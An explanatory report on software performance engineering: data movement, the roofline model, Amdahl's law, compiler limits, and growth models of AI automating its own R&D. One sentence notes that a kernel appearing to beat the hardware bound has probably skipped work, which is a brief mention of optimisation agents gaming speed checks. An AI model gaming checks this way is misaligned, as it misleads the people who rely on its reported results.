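# Automated performance engineering: how far AI can speed up its own software and hardware as chips near their limits

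## What performance engineering is and what limits a program's speed

Performance engineering is the work of changing a program, or the way a computer compiles and runs it, so that it does the same job faster or with less energy. Many programs would not fit on the machines of the 1960s and 1970s without it, as Chen recounts in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2025), the opening lecture of MIT's course on the subject. It then mattered less for some decades, because each new generation of chips ran unchanged programs faster.

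Two arguments have brought performance engineering back to attention. The first is that faster software must now provide the progress that used to come from shrinking transistors. The second is that AI systems can do this work themselves, and that the computing power they free speeds up the development of better AI. Both depend on how much faster a program could run on its machine, which an engineer can estimate with fairly simple arithmetic.

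Computing can improve at several layers. The lowest is transistors, the electronic switches that make up a chip; making them smaller leaves room for more. The next is chip design, which determines what the transistors are used to build. A GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that runs most AI, devotes its transistors to many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. The software closest to the chip consists of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into the chip's instructions, and kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or other AI chip. The next layer is algorithms, the methods of calculation; a better one reaches the same answer in fewer steps. AI has one more layer, the model, because a new design or training method may reach the same ability with less calculation. Performance engineers work mainly on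 compilers and kernels, but they often have to change the algorithm too, and they need to know the chip in detail.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, at little extra cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) expected as many as 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. He settled on the two-year pace in 1975. Dennard scaling is the rule that a transistor's power use shrinks in proportion to its area, so a chip packed with smaller transistors gives off no more heat per square millimetre. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) set out the rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

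Moore's law depended on Dennard scaling. Without it, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt, as *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, explains. While both held, clock speeds also rose. Chen compares similarly priced Apple computers that ran at 1 MHz in 1977 and 1.8 GHz in 2004. Heat then halted the rise, and manufacturers began to put several cores on each chip instead. A program written for one core gains nothing from the others until somebody rewrites it. Since then, transistors have also been shrinking more slowly.

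### Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

A running program does arithmetic and moves numbers between memory and the units that do the arithmetic. On modern chips, moving the numbers often takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

The reason lies in how a GPU stores data. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, has 80 GB of main memory in stacks beside the processor and 40 MB of shared cache on the processor itself, two thousand times less. The registers, which hold the numbers in immediate use, are even closer to the arithmetic units. Modular, a company that makes AI programming tools, puts them at 256 KB for each of the processor clusters on the H100, the A100's successor. The processor can use data in registers at once but has to wait for data from main memory to reach the chip. This main memory is called high-bandwidth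 memory (HBM), and it is slow only compared with the memory on the chip. On the still older V100, NVIDIA gives about 0.9 terabytes per second (TB/s) from main memory and 3.1 TB/s from on-chip cache. The same chip can do 125 trillion operations a second, or 139 for each byte that main memory can deliver. A program that does fewer than 139 operations with each byte leaves arithmetic units idle.

Google DeepMind's handbook *How to Scale Your Model* warns that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily end up running at only a tenth of that speed if it has to wait for a model's parameters to move around in memory. Moving data also slows programs outside AI. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) observed that memory, disks and network connections limit the speed of large applications such as web search more than processor cores do.

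### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave programmers a simple way to see which of the two limits applies. The calculation needs the chip's peak arithmetic rate, its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can move per second) and the program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of arithmetic operations the program does per byte it moves to or from memory:

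attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The limit, plotted against intensity, rises and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner is where intensity equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth. Programs to the left of it are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed them up, while those to the right are compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

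The corner's position varies a lot between machines. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing course, ATPESC (2026), give 5 to 10 operations per byte as typical. The figure is far higher for AI chips. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a textbook chapter that grew out of courses at Carnegie Mellon University, uses rounded figures to calculate about 250 operations per byte for NVIDIA's B200.

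The newer Rubin GPU, now in full production, makes a good worked example. NVIDIA lists 4 petaflops for it, or 4,000 trillion operations a second, on 16-bit numbers, and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. The corner is therefore at about 208 operations per byte. (An earlier NVIDIA article gave up to 22 TB/s, which would put it at about 182 and change neither result below.)

Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes 2 × 8,192³ operations by the standard method, or about 1.1 trillion. If the chip reads each input once and writes the result once, at two bytes per number, it moves only 0.4 GB. By contrast, when a language model with 70 billion parameters generates text for one user, it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip must fetch all the parameters from memory, 140 GB at two bytes each, and it does just one multiplication and one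 addition with each.

| On one Rubin GPU, 16-bit numbers | Large matrix multiplication | One token for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.1 trillion | 0.14 trillion |
| Data moved | 0.4 GB | 140 GB |
| Arithmetic intensity (operations per byte) | about 2,700 | 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic alone | 0.27 ms | 0.035 ms |
| Time for the data movement alone | 0.02 ms | 7.3 ms |
| What sets the limit | arithmetic | memory |

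The token needs an eighth of the arithmetic but takes at least 26 times as long, so even a perfect program would use only about 0.5% of the chip's arithmetic rate on it. The true figure is slightly lower, because the chip must also read its stored record of the conversation so far.

Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that they all share each fetch of the parameters. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, one layer of a neural network has an intensity of 1 when it handles a single input and 315 when it handles 512 at once, which is enough to move it from memory-bound to compute-bound. Serving users together raises throughput, the total work done per second, but does not make any one user's answer arrive sooner.

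The roofline also applies only when there is enough work to fill the chip. NVIDIA describes a job that does 16,000 operations on 16 bytes in a single thread, the smallest unit of work a GPU runs. Its intensity is 1,000 operations per byte, so according to the roofline, arithmetic should limit its speed. In practice, nearly all of the chip is idle, and the limit is latency, the time each step takes to finish before the next can begin.

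### Utilisation and the hardware bound

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program uses for useful work. It can be low even in well-made systems. The National Research Council noted that IBM's Power 7 processor could complete up to six instructions per clock cycle, while processors of that class averaged slightly more than one on many programs.

The hardware bound is the shortest time in which a given chip could do a given computation. To find it, an engineer calculates how long the arithmetic would take at the chip's peak arithmetic rate and how long the data movement would take at its peak memory bandwidth, then takes the longer of the two. In the examples above, the bound is 0.27 ms for the matrix multiplication and 7.3 ms for the token.

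Low utilisation on its own is poor evidence of bad code. A token generator at 0.5% utilisation may already be at its hardware bound, so a better kernel would not speed it up, whereas a matrix multiplication at 50% utilisation takes twice as long as it needs to.

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) call the hardware bound the "speed of light" and use it to judge how much improvement remains and when to stop looking for more. The bound also helps detect cheating, because a kernel that appears to beat it has probably skipped some of the work.

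However, the bound is specific to a particular computation. It is lower for an algorithm that needs fewer operations or a number format that takes fewer bytes. The rated figures are also approximate. MLC cautions that a chip's clock rate and power limit affect what it can reach in practice.

### Standard ways to make a program faster

Chen's lecture shows how large the gap can be. It presents step-by-step improvements to a program that multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows each, run on an 18-core Intel machine with a peak of 836 billion operations a second.

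| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Speedup over the line above | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loops in Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| The same loops in C | 1,156 | 18x | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5x | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3x | 0.3% |
| Work split among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18x | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3x | 12.6% |
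| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9x | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand, with other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8x | 41.7% |

The last version runs about 53,000 times as fast as the first and is slightly faster than Intel's professional library, which takes 0.41 seconds. Chen warns that matrix multiplication is an exception. Most programs start from a better baseline and have less room to improve.

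Changing the loop order speeds up the program even though the arithmetic stays the same. A processor fetches memory in blocks of neighbouring numbers. A loop that uses those neighbours next finds them already in the cache, while one that uses numbers from scattered parts of the matrix has to fetch from memory again. The new order cut the share of failed cache look-ups from 7.7% to 1.0%.

Tiling, the division into blocks in the table, takes the idea further. Each number in a matrix multiplication contributes to many results, and an untiled program may fetch it from main memory every time. A tiled program loads a small square of each matrix into fast memory and does every calculation it can with those squares before loading more. MLC calculates that with 16-bit numbers, a tile 16 wide gives 8 operations per byte and a tile 64 wide gives 32. Larger tiles are better as long as they fit in the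 fast memory.

Fusing operations saves another kind of trip to memory. Suppose one kernel adds a constant to every number in a large array, and a second kernel then replaces the negative numbers with zero. Each kernel reads and writes the whole array. A fused kernel does both steps while each number is on the chip, so it reads and writes the array only once and takes about half the time. The best-known example in AI is FlashAttention, a set of kernels for attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with others. This comparison produces a table of scores whose size grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention works through the table piece by piece on the chip and never writes the whole table to HBM.

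Parallel execution means splitting a job among many cores or arithmetic units, and how the job is split can greatly affect its speed. In Chen's example, the program took 3.18 seconds when one loop was divided among the cores and 532 seconds when a different loop was, compared with 55 seconds on a single core. Hardware can also sit idle when the work doesn't divide evenly. If a GPU with eight processor clusters receives twelve equal blocks of work, the first round fills all eight clusters and the second leaves half of them idle. Good kernels also overlap different kinds of work, loading the next tile while computing on the current one and storing the results of the previous one.

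A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once. Compilers can often insert vector instructions automatically, though the programmer may first have to allow looser rounding rules. GPUs also have Tensor Cores, units that multiply and add small blocks of a matrix in a single instruction.

Lowering numerical precision means storing each number in fewer bits, which reduces the data to move and usually raises the arithmetic rate. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaflops for 8-bit numbers and 4 for 16-bit. The token generator's bound depends only on data movement, so 8-bit parameters would lower it from 7.3 ms to about 3.6 ms. The real gain is somewhat smaller because low-precision formats often need extra scaling factors to preserve the range of the numbers. Unlike tiling, this technique can noticeably change the answer, so an engineer has to check that the model still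 works well enough.

### Amdahl's law

A fast kernel is worth only as much as its place in the whole job allows. Amdahl's law puts this exactly. If a part takes a fraction p of the total time, and an engineer makes that part s times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If one part of a program accounts for 10% of the running time, doubling that part's speed gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 1.05x, which cuts the running time by 5%. Even if the part took no time at all, the saving would be only 10%.

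This is why NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* tells programmers to begin with a profile, a measurement of where the time goes. In its sample profile, one function takes a third of the running time. Doubling that function's speed would make the program 1.2 times as fast, a much larger gain for the same effort. This approach suits AI work because, as MLC's *Modern GPU Programming For MLSys* points out, overall speed increasingly depends on a small number of kernels.

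Speeding up the same part of a program repeatedly saves less time with each improvement. If half of a 100-second job runs twice as fast, the job takes 75 seconds. Doubling the speed of that half again saves another 12.5 seconds, and further doublings cannot bring the total below 50 seconds.

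## The argument that software must take over as transistors stop shrinking

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020) that programmers could no longer count on new chips to speed up their programs. Silicon transistors cannot get much smaller, they wrote, so further gains in speed will have to come from elsewhere.

The title of the paper by Leiserson and colleagues plays on "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a 1959 address in which the physicist Richard Feynman foresaw the gains from miniaturisation (Conte, 2020, *SCIENCE Article on Driving Computer Performance After Moore's Law*). They use "Bottom" for semiconductor physics and chip manufacturing, and "Top" for software, algorithms and hardware design.

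### How fast chips led to slow software

Programmers want a program to be secure and easy to change as well as fast, and they need to finish it on time. Chen calls performance "the currency of computing" because programmers can trade some of it for these other things. While chips were improving quickly, a team could release a program that ran at half its possible speed, and a couple of years of hardware progress would make up the difference.

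Leiserson told students in a 2018 lecture, available on MIT OpenCourseWare, that for many years there had been "no real point in working too hard" on performance. He also quoted the computer scientist Michael Jackson's two rules of program optimisation. The first is not to do it, and the second, for experts only, is not to do it yet. Such warnings were reasonable because trying to make code fast often makes it unreadable.

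Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if Moore's law had ended twenty years earlier, the processors of 2020 would have been roughly 1,000 times less powerful. In their view, programmers responded to the growing computing power by taking shortcuts that saved their own time and wasted the computer's. Sometimes they did so without noticing. On a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, Leiserson repeated a company's story about an employee with a master's degree from a prestigious university who added a feature to an existing system and slowed the whole system tenfold.

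The argument is that programmers could ignore this waste while hardware was improving quickly, and that they can gain speed by removing it now that hardware is improving more slowly.

### The matrix multiplication example

Leiserson and colleagues show how much speed can still be gained from software by multiplying two matrices, starting with a four-line calculation in Python. Chen's lecture uses a later version of the same example, and its figures differ partly because the course makes some of the changes in a different order.

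| Version of the program | Speedup over Python in the *Science* paper | Speedup over Python in Chen's course |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loops in Python | 1x | 1x |
| The same loops in C | 47x | 18x |
| Loops reordered and compiler optimisation switched on | no separate step | 385x |
| Work split among the cores | 366x | 6,921x |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 6,727x | 16,197x |
| Vector instructions | 62,806x | 53,292x |

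The first change removes the time spent on interpretation. Python's interpreter reads each statement, decodes it, carries it out and updates its records before moving to the next. With 4,096 rows, it does this about 69 billion times for the innermost statement alone. A C compiler translates the program into machine instructions once, before the program runs. Java starts by interpreting the program but compiles the most frequently run parts during execution, a technique called just-in-time compilation. Chen's Java version is about nine times as fast as the Python one.

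Splitting the work among the cores made the program 7.8 times as fast in the *Science* paper and 18 times as fast in the course, probably because the course had already put the loops in a better order. Adding cores helps little when the cores are waiting for data from memory. The next change, dividing the matrices into blocks, made the program 18 times as fast in the paper but only 2.3 times as fast in the course, where the new loop order had already fixed part of the same problem. The speedup from a single optimisation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the engineer had already done.

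Chen's program makes the blocks by repeatedly splitting each matrix into quarters until the pieces fit in the cache. Each core's fastest cache has room for only one row of a matrix. The number of failed look-ups in these caches fell from 8.6 billion to 64 million.

Chen's final version also rearranges the matrices in memory to suit its vector instructions. No formula gives the best combination of such changes, and Chen tells students to write many versions and measure each one.

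### Layers of general-purpose code

The waste in most programs tends to be spread over many layers of software that people wrote for other purposes, rather than concentrated in one slow loop. Leiserson and colleagues call one source of it "reduction", which means solving a problem with code written for a different problem. The example in the *IEEE Spectrum* article is a system that has to recognise a spoken yes or no. A programmer could write one specially, but it is quicker to adapt software that recognises a wide range of words so that it responds to only two. The computer then does far more work than the task needs.

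One such shortcut may slow a program only slightly, but the losses multiply. If each layer is 80% as efficient as custom code and a program has twenty layers, it runs at 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its possible speed. That is about 87 times slower, which the article rounds to 100.

The twenty layers and the 80% efficiency are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. At 90% efficiency per layer, the total loss would be about 8x, and at 95% it would be less than 3x. The calculation also assumes that every layer slows down the whole program. By Amdahl's law, an inefficient layer slows the program much less if the program spends only a tenth of its time there.

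This kind of waste is hard to remove. By the same arithmetic, replacing one of the twenty layers with custom code makes the program only 1.25 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, engineers would have to replace about ten layers and give up the convenience that led people to reuse the code.

### Where the gains would come from

The paper names three sources of further speed. The first is software performance engineering, which the *IEEE Spectrum* article describes as the most practical choice for most companies. The article's suggestions include rewriting older software to run in parallel.

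The second is algorithms. The team recommends work on new kinds of problems, how well algorithms scale to larger inputs, and fitting algorithms to modern hardware, according to *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, MIT CSAIL's own account of the paper.

The third source is hardware architecture. The team wants designers to "streamline" chips so that they solve the same problem with fewer transistors. Designers can use simpler processor cores and fit more of them on a chip, or build a chip for one kind of work, as with the GPU. Schardl, a co-author, says such specialised hardware can run applications tens to hundreds of times faster. This part of the argument is about how engineers use transistors, so it holds even if transistors stop improving.

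Leiserson and colleagues predict that the gains from these sources will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns. Under Moore's law, smaller transistors helped nearly every program on a schedule that companies could plan around, whereas a rewrite helps one program, and the company may not know by how much until it has paid for the programmers' time. MIT CSAIL adds that improvements may be dramatic at first and then take a lot of effort for smaller returns. Chen's figures fit this pattern because the step from Python to C required no new ideas and gained far more than the final round of hand-tuning.

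According to the paper, the most promising place for this work will probably be big system components, such as operating systems or databases. One reason is that making a program much faster often means changing how it stores its data, and then changing every part that uses the data. A single organisation that controls all those parts can make the changes without negotiating with anyone, and outside users need not notice as long as the component still responds to requests in the same way.

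The other reason is that a small percentage saving is worth more money to a firm with more servers. A 1% saving frees 1,000 machines at a firm with 100,000, but less than one at a firm with ten. Thompson gives Google and Amazon as examples of companies whose data centres are so large that small software improvements bring large financial returns.

### How much an ordinary program could gain

The matrix example exaggerates what most programmers could achieve. Intel's ready-made library ran nearly as fast as Chen's final version, so a programmer could have gotten almost the whole speedup by calling it. Specialists had removed the waste years earlier, and the original version was slow mainly because it didn't use their work.

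Other people's timings support the same conclusion. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) reports a test using matrices of 1,500 rows on an old laptop. PyPy is an alternative version of Python with a just-in-time compiler.

| Program | Running time (seconds) | Speedup over standard Python |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Python | 513 | 1x |
| Python run with PyPy | 8.2 | 63x |
| Simple loops in C | 2.2 | 237x |
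| NumPy, the usual Python library for such work | 0.17 | 2,992x |

The library was by far the fastest here too, and changing to a different version of Python alone gave a 63x speedup. Switching to C gave five times the 47x speedup in the *Science* paper, so neither figure reliably predicts the gain from changing languages.

*Vectorizer* (2026) gives a better idea of what a wider range of programs could gain. It describes a tool that automatically replaces Python loops with calls to NumPy. On average, the rewritten programs ran about 75 times as fast as the originals. When both versions ran through Numba, a just-in-time compiler for Python, the rewritten programs were only 1.45 times as fast. Nearly all of the 75x speedup came from avoiding the overhead of interpreting loops, which Numba can remove without any rewriting. Both averages are geometric means, so a few extreme cases do not dominate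 them.

Still, not all waste is this easy to remove. The blog post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes several cases from one programmer's career. In one, a professor advised him to book supercomputer time for a simulation of chemical reactions. He instead spent three days rewriting the simulation in C, which made it about 100 times as fast, and ran it on his laptop in an hour.

His larger gains came from better algorithms. One program, from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, counted how often each French word appeared in sentences whose English translations contained a given English word. It checked all 900 million possible word pairs against each of 100,000 sentences, or 90 trillion checks. He changed it to go through the sentences once and count only the pairs that occurred in them, which took about 10 million steps. He reports speedups of more than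 1,000x from fixing two other algorithms in the same library.

These are one person's most striking cases, so they show that such waste exists but not how common it is. They weaken the objection that specialists have already tuned all widely used software. Intel's matrix library was close to the best anyone could write for that machine, but parts of scikit-learn were apparently far from optimal. AI software relies heavily on well-tuned libraries like Intel's for matrix multiplication, so any large gains have to come from parts other than matrix multiplication.

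### How fast algorithms have improved

A year after the *Science* paper, its co-author Thompson helped test the claim about algorithms on a much larger sample. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, or sets of methods that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly as the input got larger.

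This growth rate matters more for larger inputs. If an old method needs n² steps for an input of size n and a new one needs n × log₂ n, the new method takes about a hundredth as many steps when n is 1,000 and about one 33-millionth as many when n is a billion. Sherry and Thompson therefore calculated their results for three input sizes and compared them with processor speeds on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

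| Size of the input | Median improvement per year | Years to double at that rate | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 12 | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 3 | 43% |

Algorithms have thus been a major source of progress, at least for large inputs, but families varied widely around the medians. Nearly half improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of the gains in this last group came from replacing a method whose number of steps grew exponentially, which is impractical on any computer once the input is moderately large. For instance, the obvious way to find the best arrangement of a search tree with n items takes exponential time. Two separate advances in 1971 cut the number of steps first to about n³ and then to about n × log n, and exact methods have not improved on that since.

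The survey supports the prediction that gains would be sporadic. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so each yearly rate in the table averages one or two sudden jumps over several decades. The pace also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families that already existed, and the share was lower in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may have already reached their theoretical best, that the easier discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out. Its data end in 2019, so it covers only what people discovered before AI systems were seriously applied to this work.

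An algorithm with fewer steps in theory can still be slower in practice if it has a large fixed overhead. Sherry and Thompson checked for this by counting the actual steps in the first and last algorithms of 65% of the families, and the improvements were almost the same size. Matrix multiplication, the most important operation for AI, was an exception. They knew of no working implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors because the overhead was so large, and decades of theoretical progress had by then produced little usable speed for this operation.

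It is also unclear how much of this progress reaches everyday software. In *Paper notes*, a commentary on the *Science* paper, Mytton asks how many published algorithms end up in the programs that most programmers write. The scikit-learn cases suggest that many programs do not use even well-known methods. Programmers can speed up such programs without discovering anything new.

### Why compilers have not removed the waste

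Compilers have a poor record of recovering the available speed automatically. In 1998, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed what is now called Proebsting's law, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. Under the popular form of Moore's law, speed doubles every 18 months.

*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains where the 18-year figure came from. Proebsting assumed that programs run about four times as fast with compiler optimisations as without them, and that this gain took about 36 years of research. A factor of four is two doublings, so each doubling took 18 years. He chose the two numbers partly to get a figure that echoed Moore's law.

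Scott then measured the ratio on a workstation with two standard sets of test programs. Optimisation gave an average speedup of 3.3x on programs that mostly handle whole numbers, such as a compiler and a file compressor. On scientific programs the average was 8.1x, with individual results from 3.5x to 17.3x. Spread over the 45 years since research on optimising compilers began, those averages come to 2.8% and 4.9% a year. Hardware was then improving by about 60% a year. The 3.3x figure is slightly too low, because the compiler Scott used for the whole-number programs still did some optimisation when he switched it off, but correcting for that could not close the gap.

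Scott cites one defender of compiler research, the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who said that nobody would turn down a free 3.3x speedup. Pugh also said that good optimisation lets programmers use more convenient languages without losing too much speed. *moores law of code optimization* (2015), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, and the comments on it add that some optimisations eventually move into the hardware, and that even 3–4% a year saves a great deal of time and energy. The low rate also compares better once hardware stops improving by 60% a year.

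Proebsting's law concerns programs that nobody rewrites, so it does not refute Leiserson and colleagues. In Chen's version of the matrix example, the two steps that the compiler carried out by itself gave a combined speedup of only about 6x. The other steps required a programmer to change the language, the order of the loops or the arrangement of the data. Slow progress in compilers helps explain why so much waste remained in 2020.

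Recovering the waste also takes skilled labour, and the gains take work to keep. *The Scalability-Efficiency/Maintainability-Portability Trade-off in Simulation Software Engineering* (2016) examines another matrix multiplication and finds that the code becomes harder to maintain and to move to other machines as it gets closer to the hardware's peak. At almost 50% of peak, a reader could no longer understand it intuitively. Programmers may have to redo much of the work for the next chip. The *IEEE Spectrum* article calls updating existing programs "a huge undertaking" and warns that too few programmers have the training for it.

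## The argument that AI-made optimisations feed back into AI progress

Removing waste from software takes skills that few programmers have but AI systems could supply. An AI system that writes fast code can speed up the programs that train and run AI. This frees computing power, which the developer can use for more AI research, including the search for further speedups. If each round of speedups helps research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding more, progress can keep accelerating without new chips.

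Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on an explosion driven by software alone. Software here includes training data, training methods and new kinds of AI, so performance engineering is only one part of the feedback loop.

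### What freed computing power can do

Suppose a developer runs its AI researchers on 10,000 chips, and faster kernels make the whole workload run 1.25 times as fast. The same chips now do the work of 12,500. The developer can use the extra capacity to run more copies of the AI researchers, test more ideas or train a larger model, though it has to divide the capacity among these uses.

The number of copies could be very large because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the hardware used to train a leading model of the time could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number rises as models grow. Under the usual rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data, a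 model trained with 100 times as much computing power needs only ten times as much to run, so the training hardware can run ten times as many copies.

Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's computing power could already support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The calculation assumes that AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, which may not happen. Forethought considers a case in which the first systems able to do all the research need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, so making them cheaper to run would be especially valuable.

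Chip design has long had this kind of feedback, because better chips run better design tools. The difference with AI, according to Chan and colleagues, is how much of the work it could take over. As AI systems do a larger share of the research, each software advance speeds up more of that research. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025.

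### Why code speed is a good target for automation

Research is easier to automate when a computer can check the results, and speed is unusually easy to measure. An AI system can write a new version of a kernel, run it and the old version on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time both on the real chip. If the new version is wrong or no faster, the system discards it and tries again. It can do this thousands of times without waiting for a person.

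The same tests can help train AI models to program better. Chan and colleagues point out that much recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. A timer and a trusted reference program can automatically score attempts at fast code.

Most other AI research takes longer to check. To find out whether a new model design is better, researchers must train models with it, and a result from small models may not hold for large ones. A full training run can take three months or more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore expect AI to help more with tasks such as making models cheaper to run than with designing new ones. The test results they collect fit this expectation. Recent AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation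 problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

A kernel can pass the checks on the test inputs and still give wrong answers on others, and a large speedup in one kernel may barely speed up the whole system. But an engineer can catch many such failures by testing more inputs and timing the full job, which still takes much less compute than a training run.

### The growth model and its threshold

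Each saving in compute lets the developer run more AI researchers, but later savings take more research because the easiest ones are found first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary world in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The world starts with one researcher, whose first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two. The table shows the next doublings under two assumptions about how fast the work gets harder.

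| | Each doubling needs 3 times as many papers as the last | Each doubling needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months taken | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Progress slows in the first case and speeds up in the second. In the second case, the doubling times never add up to more than eight months, however many there are, so efficiency would become infinite by then. Real software would reach physical limits first. Progress would continue at a constant pace if each doubling needed exactly twice as much research as the last.

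The general version is a growth model that economists use for research of all kinds, based on work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A is proportional to I^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much AI capability a fixed amount of hardware yields. I is research input, the amount of research at a given time. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

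The returns parameter r is λ/β. When software efficiency A grows at a steady rate, I^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of research input I equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore r is also the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I, which is how researchers usually estimate it.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so I rises in proportion to A. (Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the same assumption.) Putting A in place of I gives:

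growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), which equals A^(β(r−1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows, and when r is exactly 1, growth stays steady. Each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last. The next table uses β = 1 and a first doubling of six months, which is about the pace Forethought estimated for AI software in 2025.

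| With β = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate is proportional to | A^0.5 | a constant | A^(−0.3) |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 | 1 | 1.23 |
| First five doublings (months) | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 |
| Time to become 32 times as efficient | 17 months | 30 months | 47 months |

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but β affects how quickly. With β = 1, an r of 1.5 means that λ is 1.5, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast. That is hard to believe if researchers duplicate each other's work, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rules out any λ above 1 for this reason. If λ is 1 instead, an r of 1.5 makes each doubling take 0.79 times as long as the last, so growth still accelerates, but more gently. With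 λ still at 1, an r of 0.7 makes each doubling take 1.35 times as long as the last, which is the figure Forethought gives.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In Forethought's example with an r of 0.7, the arrival of a huge AI workforce cuts the time for the first doubling of software efficiency to one month. Each later doubling takes longer, with the fifth taking 100 days, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

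The threshold also rises if people still do part of the research, because doubling software efficiency then less than doubles research input. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates if the percentage rise in research input from a 1% gain in software efficiency, multiplied by r, is more than 1. If a 1% gain adds only 0.5% to research input, r has to be above 2.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that these estimates may also be somewhat too high, because some algorithms work better at larger scale and training runs were growing when researchers collected the data. The simple model also ignores the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back research.

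### Efficiency gains and capability gains

In the growth model, a large number of weak AI researchers can substitute for a smaller number of good ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much research they produce per unit of computing power on those tasks. Halving the computing power needed to run a model is an efficiency gain, and building a model that can plan experiments no earlier model could is a capability gain. When AI gets better at a task it could already do, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, while Forethought counts it as capability.

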